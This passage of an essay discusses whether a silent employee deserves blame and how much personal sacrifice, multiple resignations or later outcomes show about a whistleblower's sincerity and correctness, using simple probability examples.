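In the last case, Ben might be wrong to stay silent, and he might think so himself for years. But a decent person would still hesitate to condemn him, because he has an excuse that most people would accept from a friend.

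Whether blame is fair also depends on who is blaming. Bouville says that anyone who wants to condemn a silent employee should first be sure they would have acted differently. Applied strictly, that rule would prevent people from criticising almost any failure of courage, including a general's or a president's. It's more reasonable as a rule for strangers commenting online. The parent of a patient who died in the attack could fairly be angry with Ben without first proving her own courage.

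### Is sacrifice good evidence?

Sacrificing something to speak up is good evidence of sincerity. Suppose 50 of 100 public critics mean what they say and 50 mainly want attention. If 10 of the sincere critics would give up $250,000 to speak, but only one of the others would, then 10 of the 11 who give up the money are sincere. Knowing that a critic gave it up therefore raises the chance that they are sincere from 50% to 91%.

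The evidence is a little weaker when people have other reasons to leave. Someone who was unhappy at work, or already had a better offer, gives up less than it seems. A person who expects AI to cause a catastrophe within a few years may also put little value on shares that vest after four years. His sacrifice still shows that he believes his warning, because he wouldn't discount the shares otherwise, but it is weaker evidence of how much he would give up for other people.

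Willingness to sacrifice a job is much weaker evidence that someone is right than that they are sincere. Suppose 100 people give sincere warnings, 30 about real dangers and 70 that are false alarms. If one in ten is willing to lose a job over the warning, whether or not the danger is real, three of those ten people will be right and seven will be wrong. The chance that a warning is correct is still 30%. If people warning of real dangers have better evidence and are twice as likely to be willing to lose a job, the chance rises to 46% (six out of 13), which is useful but far from proof.

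Several resignations can be stronger evidence of a serious problem than one, but only if the number is surprising for a company of that size. If one employee in 1,000 would resign in protest over almost any serious disagreement, a company with 5,000 staff should expect about five such resignations even if nothing is badly wrong. Fifty would be harder to explain this way, especially if they came from teams that had seen different evidence.

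Outcomes can also mislead people. If Ben goes public, nothing is fixed and no attack follows, many people will call him an alarmist. But he put the chance of an attack at 10%, so even if he was right, there would be no attack nine times out of ten. Bouville notes that nobody envies an employee who loses his job over a product that turns out to be safe. We pity him, which suggests we think he may have done the right thing and are glad we didn't have to.

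Impure motives don't make a warning false either. Someone who exposes a real flaw for revenge or a reward has still exposed it, and as Bouville points out, a person whose life he saves has good reason to thank him. Someone has to look at Ben's test results to find out whether he is right about the software.
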